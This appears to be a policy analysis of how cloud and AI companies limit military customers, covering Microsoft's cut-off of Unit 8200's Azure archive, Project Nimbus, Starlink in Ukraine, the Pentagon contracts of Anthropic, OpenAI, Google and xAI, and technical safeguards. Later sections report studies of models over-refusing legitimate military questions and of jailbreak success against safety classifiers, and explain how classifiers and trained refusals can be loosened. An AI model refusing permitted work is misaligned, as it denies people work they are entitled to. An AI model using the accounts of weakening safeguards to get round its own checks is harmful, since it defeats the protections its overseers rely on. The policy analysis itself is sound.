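Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check how many lives it saved. Unit 8200 failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that critics have blamed the unit's reliance on technology. That failure doesn't clearly show how useful the archive was, because an intelligence officer told +972 that enthusiasm for storing calls from Gaza grew after the attack.

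Microsoft reported in May 2025 that it had investigated its Israeli contracts by interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). After the August articles, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. It also said that its leaders had not known the unit was storing civilians' calls, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

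On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had switched off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's August statement that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

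By then the unit had probably removed the calls. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* states that up to 8,000 terabytes of data was quickly moved out of the Dutch data centre after the August articles. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, according to CBS News. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not harmed operations. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is believable because seven weeks passed between the first articles and the cut-off.

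The affair then affected Microsoft's own staff. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at headquarters worried that some Israeli employees had not been open about what they knew. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026, as did several other managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli branch, but company sources quoted in Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* denied this.

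Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company confirmed the September findings and promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, regular checks on existing ones, and an anonymous way for employees to report concerns. It still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation. It may also face more legal trouble in Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's data regulator and accused the company's Irish business of helping process illegal surveillance data, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025).

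### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could act partly because the ministry had bought Azure on standard commercial terms. Amazon and Google work under a different arrangement, Project Nimbus, a contract they won in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israel's ministries and armed forces from new data centres inside the country (Globes, *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*). Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, which helps explain why so much of the military data it held was in Europe.

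In autumn 2025 the three news organisations that had exposed the Azure archive described the Nimbus terms, using leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, as republished by The Wire, reports that one term forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks the companies' own rules. The companies reportedly can't suspend or withdraw the service either. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google or Amazon could discover the same kind of use that Microsoft found and have no contractual right to respond as Microsoft did.

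The other unusual term concerns foreign courts, which can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to warn Israel of such orders by paying it a small sum that matched the dialling code of the country involved. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

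Israel had practical reasons for these demands. In 2022 its justice ministry warned that European laws on companies' human rights duties could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel. A government that moves its records onto a foreign company's computers also needs to know that employee protests won't interrupt service to its hospitals or air defences. The US government's rule against supplier shut-offs has a similar purpose. Domestic data centres reduce the legal risk from abroad, though an enemy might treat them as military targets.

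In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for facial recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The photographs may show far fewer people, since one person can appear in many of them. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), a Greek-language summary, says the military had told Amazon about this use. If so, the problem in this case was not a lack of information about what the customer was doing.

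### How much a provider can know

Microsoft based its conclusions on financial records, internal documents and messages between employees, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments protect hospitals, newspapers and dissidents as well as intelligence agencies, so abandoning them to catch one abusive customer would be a mistake.

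What a provider can see depends largely on where the customer's data is and who holds the encryption keys.

| Arrangement | What the provider can usually see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud account | Who the customer is, how much it stores and where, and which services it uses; sometimes the content, if the contract allows | Storage, computing and AI services |
| Cloud account with keys only the customer holds | The same account records, but not the stored content | The same services |
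| Classified cloud with no internet connection | Whatever staff with security clearance learn and are allowed to report | Often only updates, repairs and new equipment |
| Software on the customer's own servers | Little beyond licences and requests for updates | Updates and sometimes licences |
| Satellite internet | Where a terminal is and how much data it sends, but not encrypted messages | One terminal or a whole area |

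Encryption usually hides less from a cloud provider once a customer uses its AI services. A company can store an encrypted recording without knowing what is in it, but its transcription software normally has to decrypt the recording to turn it into text. Special processors can keep the contents hidden from the provider even during transcription. Microsoft could still notice, without reading any of the data, that a military customer was storing thousands of terabytes and using AI services heavily.

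A sovereign cloud, which keeps a government's data under that country's control, can further limit what the provider sees. Microsoft admitted in 2025 that its reviews did not cover the ministry's own servers or Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. Its finding of "no evidence" of harm therefore applied only to the military computing it could examine.

Employees may know more than the account records show. One intelligence source told +972 that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Some employees on the project had served in the unit or were still reservists in it. Sources told Davies and Abraham that staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military.

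Better reporting channels can help with divided loyalty, but secrecy laws are a harder obstacle. An engineer with a foreign government's security clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the work is for, and Microsoft has promised to examine how it manages such clearances. A company could ask for an independent inspector trusted by both sides and cleared to see the work, but a government with several competing suppliers would have little reason to agree.

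### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX runs Starlink, an internet service that connects small ground terminals to thousands of satellites. The company can turn coverage on or off area by area, so it can affect a battle without reading a customer's messages. Ukraine has depended on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its forces use the service to command troops, aim artillery and watch live video from drones.

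In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, had told engineers to cut satellite coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least 100 terminals lost service, some Ukrainian units lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong, and Musk had written a few months before the report that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav in November 2022, so the outage may have delayed the recapture by weeks and prevented Ukraine from trapping Russian soldiers there.

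In a better-known incident near Crimea, Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate Starlink around Sevastopol so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Musk declined. He argued in 2023 that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched the service off, but he later corrected this.

In early 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control to help Ukraine. Russian forces had been buying terminals through intermediaries and had begun mounting them on attack drones, which made the drones harder to jam. After Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked for help, SpaceX cut off terminals moving at a drone's speed. In February it allowed only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities to work in the country. SpaceX needed Ukraine's list of registered terminals because it could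 see where a terminal was but not which army was holding it. Some Ukrainian units with unregistered terminals, many of them gifts from volunteers, also lost their connection.

Russian units along the front lost their Starlink connections within days. AFP calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. The institute thought the Ukrainian counterattacks probably took advantage of the Starlink block. The timing supports this, although in the same weeks Russia was also slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on.

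### When withdrawal works

Withdrawing a service is most effective when the customer has no comparable alternative. In spring 2025 Ukraine had more than 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from Eutelsat, the main European alternative. The Russian units that lost Starlink in 2026 had no comparable service either. Both armies could use radio and fibre-optic cables instead, but they could not switch quickly or everywhere.

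Cloud storage is much easier to replace. Unit 8200 had time to move its archive and a choice of suppliers. One source had told +972 that it would have cost the unit much less to buy its own servers than to use Azure. By May 2026, according to estimates in Globes, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The best available evidence therefore suggests that the surveillance continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

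That may still be worth doing, because a company is responsible for its own conduct, and moving a large system costs money and takes engineers away from other work. If the three largest cloud companies all refused to host such an archive, the unit might have to choose which calls to keep, as it did before 2021, or it could buy more servers. Nimbus makes a joint refusal unlikely for now.

Suddenly withdrawing a service can also do harm. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common, and he questions how well companies can judge which surveillance programmes are justified. The Starlink outage in 2022 shows why a government might worry, since a single executive reportedly changed the course of an operation without having to explain himself to voters in Ukraine or his own country. A company could reduce the danger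 by publishing its rules in advance and giving notice before it acts, but notice also gives an intelligence agency time to copy its archive to computers the supplier does not control.

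## Usage policies and contract terms

Many AI companies publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with a product, and they can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Some also name red lines, uses they say they will not permit for any customer. A defence ministry, however, usually negotiates its own contract, which normally prevails where it differs from the public policy. The public policy can therefore be a poor guide to what soldiers may do with the same model.

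### How the bans became exceptions

Google wrote the best-known early limits in June 2018, after its staff revolted over Project Maven. In its AI principles, it pledged not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but a weapons project could meet both conditions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a colleague defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead AI development.

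OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name until January 2024. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cyber defence. The October 2025 version forbids malicious cyber activity, election interference, and developing, buying or using weapons. It also forbids national security and intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved, so the company can make an exception for an agency without changing the public text.

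Meta also made an exception to its policy for the open-weight Llama models, which bans military use and espionage. In November 2024 it announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the permission to allied countries. The policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the ban. A few days before the 2024 announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta had not authorised this but could do little about it. The ban had mostly constrained organisations that respect licences, such as American defence contractors.

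In June 2024, Anthropic announced the first exceptions to its usage policy. Selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but the company kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, however, a separate policy for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By the time its dispute with the Pentagon became public, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions and was defending only these two.

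### The "any lawful use" memorandum

Hegseth tried to end such restrictions in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon had already made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks on whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

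The memorandum's reasoning is mostly about speed. Hegseth described military AI as a race, asked for new models within 30 days of their public release, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as people want. He did not explain how usage policies slow the military down, but they could do so if officers who switch between models had to remember what each supplier allowed, and if lawyers had to negotiate each policy.

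The order appears under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" about responsible AI, next to an instruction to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* notes that the document does not mention the ethical use of AI. The document also leaves in place the department's existing policy on human control of weapons, so commanders could differ on how to read the two together.

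Officials' second argument in the dispute with Anthropic was about who should be in charge. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The accusation was crude, but the principle behind it is serious, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company.

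Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his emails to Michael, he defended the two limits partly by saying they came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Such a limit resembles a crane's load rating, which the manufacturer is entitled to set even though the customer decides what to lift. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, which Anthropic thought Claude could not yet operate reliably, but less well for surveillance, because Anthropic was partly worried that AI would be too good at it.

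Requiring use to be "lawful" also adds little protection in the two areas Anthropic had chosen, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because US law offers little there. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may also feed the personal data they buy to AI systems, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance.

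In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expected the new language to clash with companies' usual safety rules and suggested that some might need a separate military product. The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for other agencies, has been more flexible. It had drafted a similar clause covering "any lawful Government purpose" but pulled back from that wording in a new draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

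### Four sets of terms

Of the four companies, only OpenAI has published any clauses from its agreement for classified networks, and it has not published the full text. Anthropic's position is clear from its own statements and from court records, including emails between Amodei and Michael released at the end of June (Constantin, *Anthropic*, 2026). Google's terms are known from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. xAI's terms remain secret, apart from its agreement to "all lawful use".

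| | Anthropic (sought) | OpenAI (signed February, amended March) | Google (signed April) | xAI (signed February) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording available | Court records and company statements | Published extracts | Press reports | None |
| What the terms rule out | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Intentional surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons or making other high-stakes decisions where the rules require a human | Nothing firmly; domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | Nothing known |
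| Standard | The company's own limits | Law and Pentagon policy | Law, plus "appropriate" oversight | Law |
| Who interprets the terms first | Reportedly the company | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Presumably the Pentagon |
| Do later changes in law count? | Not for the two bans | No, says OpenAI; the extracts are unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the company block a use? | It claimed no say over individual operations | It says it controls its safeguards and can end the contract after a breach | No, and it must adjust safeguards on request | Unknown |

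The most important difference is who interprets the terms. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), by a scholar of procurement law, argues that Anthropic wanted bans it could enforce itself, while OpenAI described similar limits by referring to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. If OpenAI disagreed with an interpretation, it would generally have to contest it afterwards, perhaps for months or years. The usual law on federal contract disputes does not cover "other transaction" agreements like OpenAI's 2025 award, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

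Under OpenAI's clause on weapons, the model may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control in a particular case, the clause does not require it either.

That makes it important whether the Pentagon can change the policy later, especially since Trump has ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But the published extract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply, but they are not public.

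*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that drew on readers' research into national security law, quotes OpenAI's head of national security as saying that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing. The post also notes that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the relevant rules by itself. One party's private intent is weak protection if the contract does not record it.

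OpenAI and Google also differ over technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google also gave up any "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such term in the published extracts of OpenAI's contract but warned that unpublished parts might weaken the company's assurances.

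OpenAI's safeguards could block a use that its contract permits as lawful, and the published text has no rule for which would prevail. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept its safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them", and that he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

The wider agreements in May may have changed the terms. In July Warren asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had refused Anthropic.

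### Ranking targets for drones that fire by themselves

Suppose an officer asks a model to rank 40 vehicles that reconnaissance drones have spotted. The list goes straight to armed drones, which attack the vehicles in ranked order without further approval.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare should cover this request, because the ranking determines whom the drones attack first and nobody reviews it. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that Claude only wrote a list and that other software did the killing. The public wording does not define how directly a model must be involved in an attack for the ban to apply. But Anthropic's unsuccessful proposal for the drone-swarm contest kept Claude out of target selection, so the company would probably consider the request forbidden.

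The US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model, so it might never learn of a breach.

Whether OpenAI's terms allow the ranking depends on whether Pentagon policy requires human control of these particular drones. If senior officials had approved the drones under Directive 3000.09, the clause would seem to allow it. The Pentagon could also argue that the model was not acting "independently," as the clause puts it, because an officer asked for the list. OpenAI's safeguards might still block the request, as those in the consumer version of ChatGPT do. Keeping the model in the cloud, which OpenAI also presents as a protection, would not prevent the ranking.

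Google's wording fits the example best because it names target selection. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight. In practice, the Pentagon would judge what is appropriate, and it might decide that the officer who launched the drones provided enough oversight. If Gemini's filters blocked the request, Google would have to adjust them when asked.

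No known term in xAI's agreement would prevent Grok from ranking the vehicles. The officer would only have to conclude that the attack was lawful.

The request would be acceptable under all four sets of terms if the officer checked the list and approved each target before the drones attacked. Claude would then be supporting a human decision, which Anthropic did not ask to ban. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the war in Iran through Maven while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over its two limits.

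### Biology, hacking and propaganda

None of the contract wording made public restricts biological design, offensive cyber operations or influence campaigns aimed at foreigners. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. Anthropic and Google named only surveillance and weapons. The companies' public policies do forbid ordinary customers from designing biological weapons or breaking into other people's computers, so the written rules are stricter for them than for the Pentagon.

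That leaves the law, which bans biological weapons outright but restricts hacking much less, and propaganda aimed at foreigners probably least of all.

OpenAI's March amendment could indirectly limit its technology's use for hacking. The company says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations, is a combatant command rather than an intelligence agency, so the exclusion may not cover it.

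The surveillance limits also protect only people in the United States or Americans abroad. A US agency could build an archive of a foreign population's phone calls, like the one Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers, without breaching any of the surveillance terms that Anthropic sought or that OpenAI and Google signed.

### "Not intended for" and "intentionally"

Lawyers usually write a binding ban with "shall not". If one side breaks the ban, the other can seek a remedy. Google's agreement reportedly says that its system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two sensitive purposes. The first phrase describes the parties' intent at signing, and the second is closer to advice. Experts told Nolan that neither creates an obligation Google could enforce. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it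 "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Soft wording can still have some effect. An officer who ignored it might have to explain why to an inspector or a congressional committee, and the Pentagon could use it when writing its own instructions to staff. But those effects depend on the government being willing to police itself, and on someone finding out when the wording is ignored.

OpenAI's amendment has firmer wording but a different weakness. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". If an analyst asked a model to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the answer included the movements of 3,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to watch them. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers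 such foreseeable results.

Even so, the amendment improved on the February text, which forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new version also forbids deliberate tracking with personal data bought from brokers, a practice experts consider lawful today. It would also be hard to claim that a programme built to track Americans did so unintentionally.

Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" (Urwin, 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). Her statement repeats the disputed wording without explaining how Google would enforce it.

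OpenAI also says that the Pentagon itself considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. It argues that its safeguards and security-cleared staff protect its red lines better than a usage policy could. In September its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". This promise is broader than the published clause, which applies only where the rules require human control. Either Evans simplified the contract's terms in describing them, or an unpublished part of the contract goes further.

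Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's contract language before its rivals signed theirs. In February it said the latest draft made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The two companies had publicly named almost the same red lines, so they disagreed largely about whether citing existing law was enough to protect those limits.

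### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Google's employees made the company give up its contract for Project Maven, a military project. About 4,000 of roughly 85,000 staff signed a petition against it, and around a dozen resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published the company's AI principles. The military continued with Maven.

Staff tried again in April 2026, when news spread that Google was about to accept classified work. More than 600, out of a workforce that had grown to around 190,000, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, they feared "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses and warned that AI systems can centralise power and make mistakes. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company signed at 4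 p.m. on Monday, 27 April, while researchers were still protesting. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Even 1,000 signatures were about 0.5% of the workforce, compared with nearly 5% in 2018. Fear of losing their jobs probably explains part of the difference. Technology companies have cut many jobs since 2018, and managers hope that AI can replace some engineers. Google also fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests over its work for Israel, and Pichai told the rest that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

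Organising had become harder too. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. According to the DeepMind researcher, many staff did not know about the new agreement because Google never clearly announced it. In 2018 staff could object to a specific project that analysed drone video, whereas in 2026 they were objecting to general access to Gemini on secret networks, where they could not see how the military used it.

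Google's leaders also had less reason to give in. In 2018 they could leave Maven without falling behind a rival. By late April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful use", and Anthropic's refusal had led to a ban from military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could find other suppliers fairly quickly. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic's models, Michael told Vincent and other reporters.

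Protest had more effect at OpenAI, where customers also protested. After the company announced its agreement on 28 February, users boycotted ChatGPT, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. By 2 March Altman had announced the amendment on surveillance and admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Critics could find the gaps in OpenAI's contract because the company had published enough of it. Google drew much less attention and published none of its contract.

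## Technical limits on military use

A ban in a contract works only if the company learns of a breach and can act on it, whereas a technical limit can block a request without anyone monitoring use, as long as the customer cannot remove it. Companies can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers on requests and answers, have their own staff monitor use, and keep the model on computers they control.

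All of these technical limits are harder to maintain in military use. The company can't see most activity on a classified network, a contract may let the government change the safeguards, and the company loses all control of a model once it releases the weights.

| Limit | On a classified network | If the government can change settings | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of training | Still works | Still works, unless the government can also have the model retrained | Weaker, because others can train the model further |
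| Trained refusals | Still work | Still work, unless the company has to supply a version that refuses less | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Classifiers | Work if the company can install and update them there | The government can have them loosened or removed | Users need not run them |
| Monitoring by cleared staff | Works where the government gives them access | Depends on what they may still see | Impossible |
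| Cloud-only deployment | Works in part, because the company needs permission to reach the machines | Keeps the weights with the company but may not keep the safeguards | Ends |

### Leaving material out of training

Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, made it worse at making predictions about human viruses, as intended, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Vaccine researchers get the same poor predictions as people working on weapons, so the precaution also hinders medical research. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that filtering training data may not be enough by itself once a model's weights (its parameters) are public.

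A government may also hold the data that the developer left out of the model's training. If a company trains the model further on classified records, as the Pentagon has discussed, that training could add the data back.

Hacking skill is harder to remove, because much of it comes from ordinary programming. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its latest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this had only a limited effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over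 K3. An attacker could also download a higher-scoring Chinese rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the cut probably didn't affect what K3 had already learned. Legitimate programmers seem to have lost little. The released model scored 65.7% on a general coding test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, though comparing it with the uncut version would better show how much the cut affected its coding ability.

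Some military uses require the same knowledge as civilian ones, so developers cannot remove only the dangerous material. Removing all information about maps, vehicles and persuasion from a model would make it bad at choosing targets and writing propaganda, but also useless to delivery companies and advertising agencies.

### Refusals and the military's objection

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it works even on a classified network with no connection to the company. The government cannot turn it off through a setting but can ask for a version that refuses less often.

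Military users object that people can die if a model refuses a request in combat. A medic who asks how to treat someone exposed to a nerve agent, for example, might get a warning about chemical weapons instead of an answer. LexBlog quotes a January 2026 speech in which Hegseth put the objection more broadly: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

Public models refuse many legitimate military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1%, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%, the highest rate. Some models also gave vague answers or changed the subject, and one did so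 21.3% of the time.

A typical soldier would probably see lower rates, because the veterans wrote realistic questions that they thought a model might classify as unsafe, and because the companies adapt some of their models for military customers. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force) and military ethics. The researchers had checked the questions beforehand to keep violence out, which would make refusals less likely. The few refusals tended to come on questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may attack or how they must handle detainees. Words like "engage" seemed to trigger some of them.

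The refusal rates on the veterans' questions thus overstate the problem, and those on the multiple-choice questions probably understate it. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro refused at rates between these two in the WARBENCH scenarios, which involved decisions about attacks.

None of these tests followed soldiers on operations, so they don't show how often a refusal delays a decision or leads to a death. Wrong answers may be more dangerous than refusals because soldiers are less likely to notice them. Even the best models in ARMOR 2025 got almost 5% of the questions wrong. The objection to refusals is most convincing for a medic or a bomb-disposal team with no time to ask anyone else. It is weaker for an officer choosing targets, who may be able to use a short delay to check the decision.

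### Classifiers on requests and answers

A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24%.

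Those ordinary requests came from the company's general customers. Soldiers and defence scientists regularly write about weapons, so the same classifiers would probably interrupt them much more often. In the test with the veterans' questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank answer 12.8% of the time, presumably because a filter blocked the response.

Biological classifiers are a particular problem for defence laboratories, because defensive and offensive questions can look the same. A company can exempt a laboratory from the classifier, but it then has to trust the laboratory's description of its work. The refusals SecureBio recorded from the customer versions of GPT-6.2 Astra are encouraging for ordinary accounts, but they are weak evidence of what an exempt customer could obtain.

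A classifier is a separate program, so a government with a right to change settings can have it loosened without changing the model. FitzGerald and colleagues consider such filters much easier to remove than trained refusals, and Google has agreed to adjust its filters on request. A classifier can run on a classified network, but if the company can't see what the classifier blocks there, it will struggle to correct mistakes.

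### Monitoring by cleared staff

Someone has to examine what the classifiers flag, and on a classified network that person needs a security clearance. OpenAI says cleared engineers will help the government and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it does not say how many there will be or whether they can stop an operation.

Staff could read only a small part of the traffic. Warren cites a Pentagon statement that its employees had written tens of millions of requests to AI tools in five months. If the total was 20 million, that is about 130,000 a day, and reviewing each for one minute would take around 280 people working full-time. The volume on classified networks is secret and may be much lower, but staff would still depend on classifiers to pick out the requests worth reading.

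People can understand circumstances that a classifier can't, such as what kind of weapon a plan is for. But the government decides what they may see, and secrecy rules may prevent them from reporting a concern to headquarters. OpenAI's engineers may also work at combatant commands, where their job is to help officers use the model, so they may find it awkward to police those officers.

### Keeping the model in the cloud

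OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified networks only through the cloud and does not put its models on devices such as drones. This keeps the customer from holding the model weights and lets the company update its safeguards. It may also let the company end access, as Microsoft did with some Israeli services. But a military unit loses the model whenever it loses its connection, which is most likely under jamming or attack.

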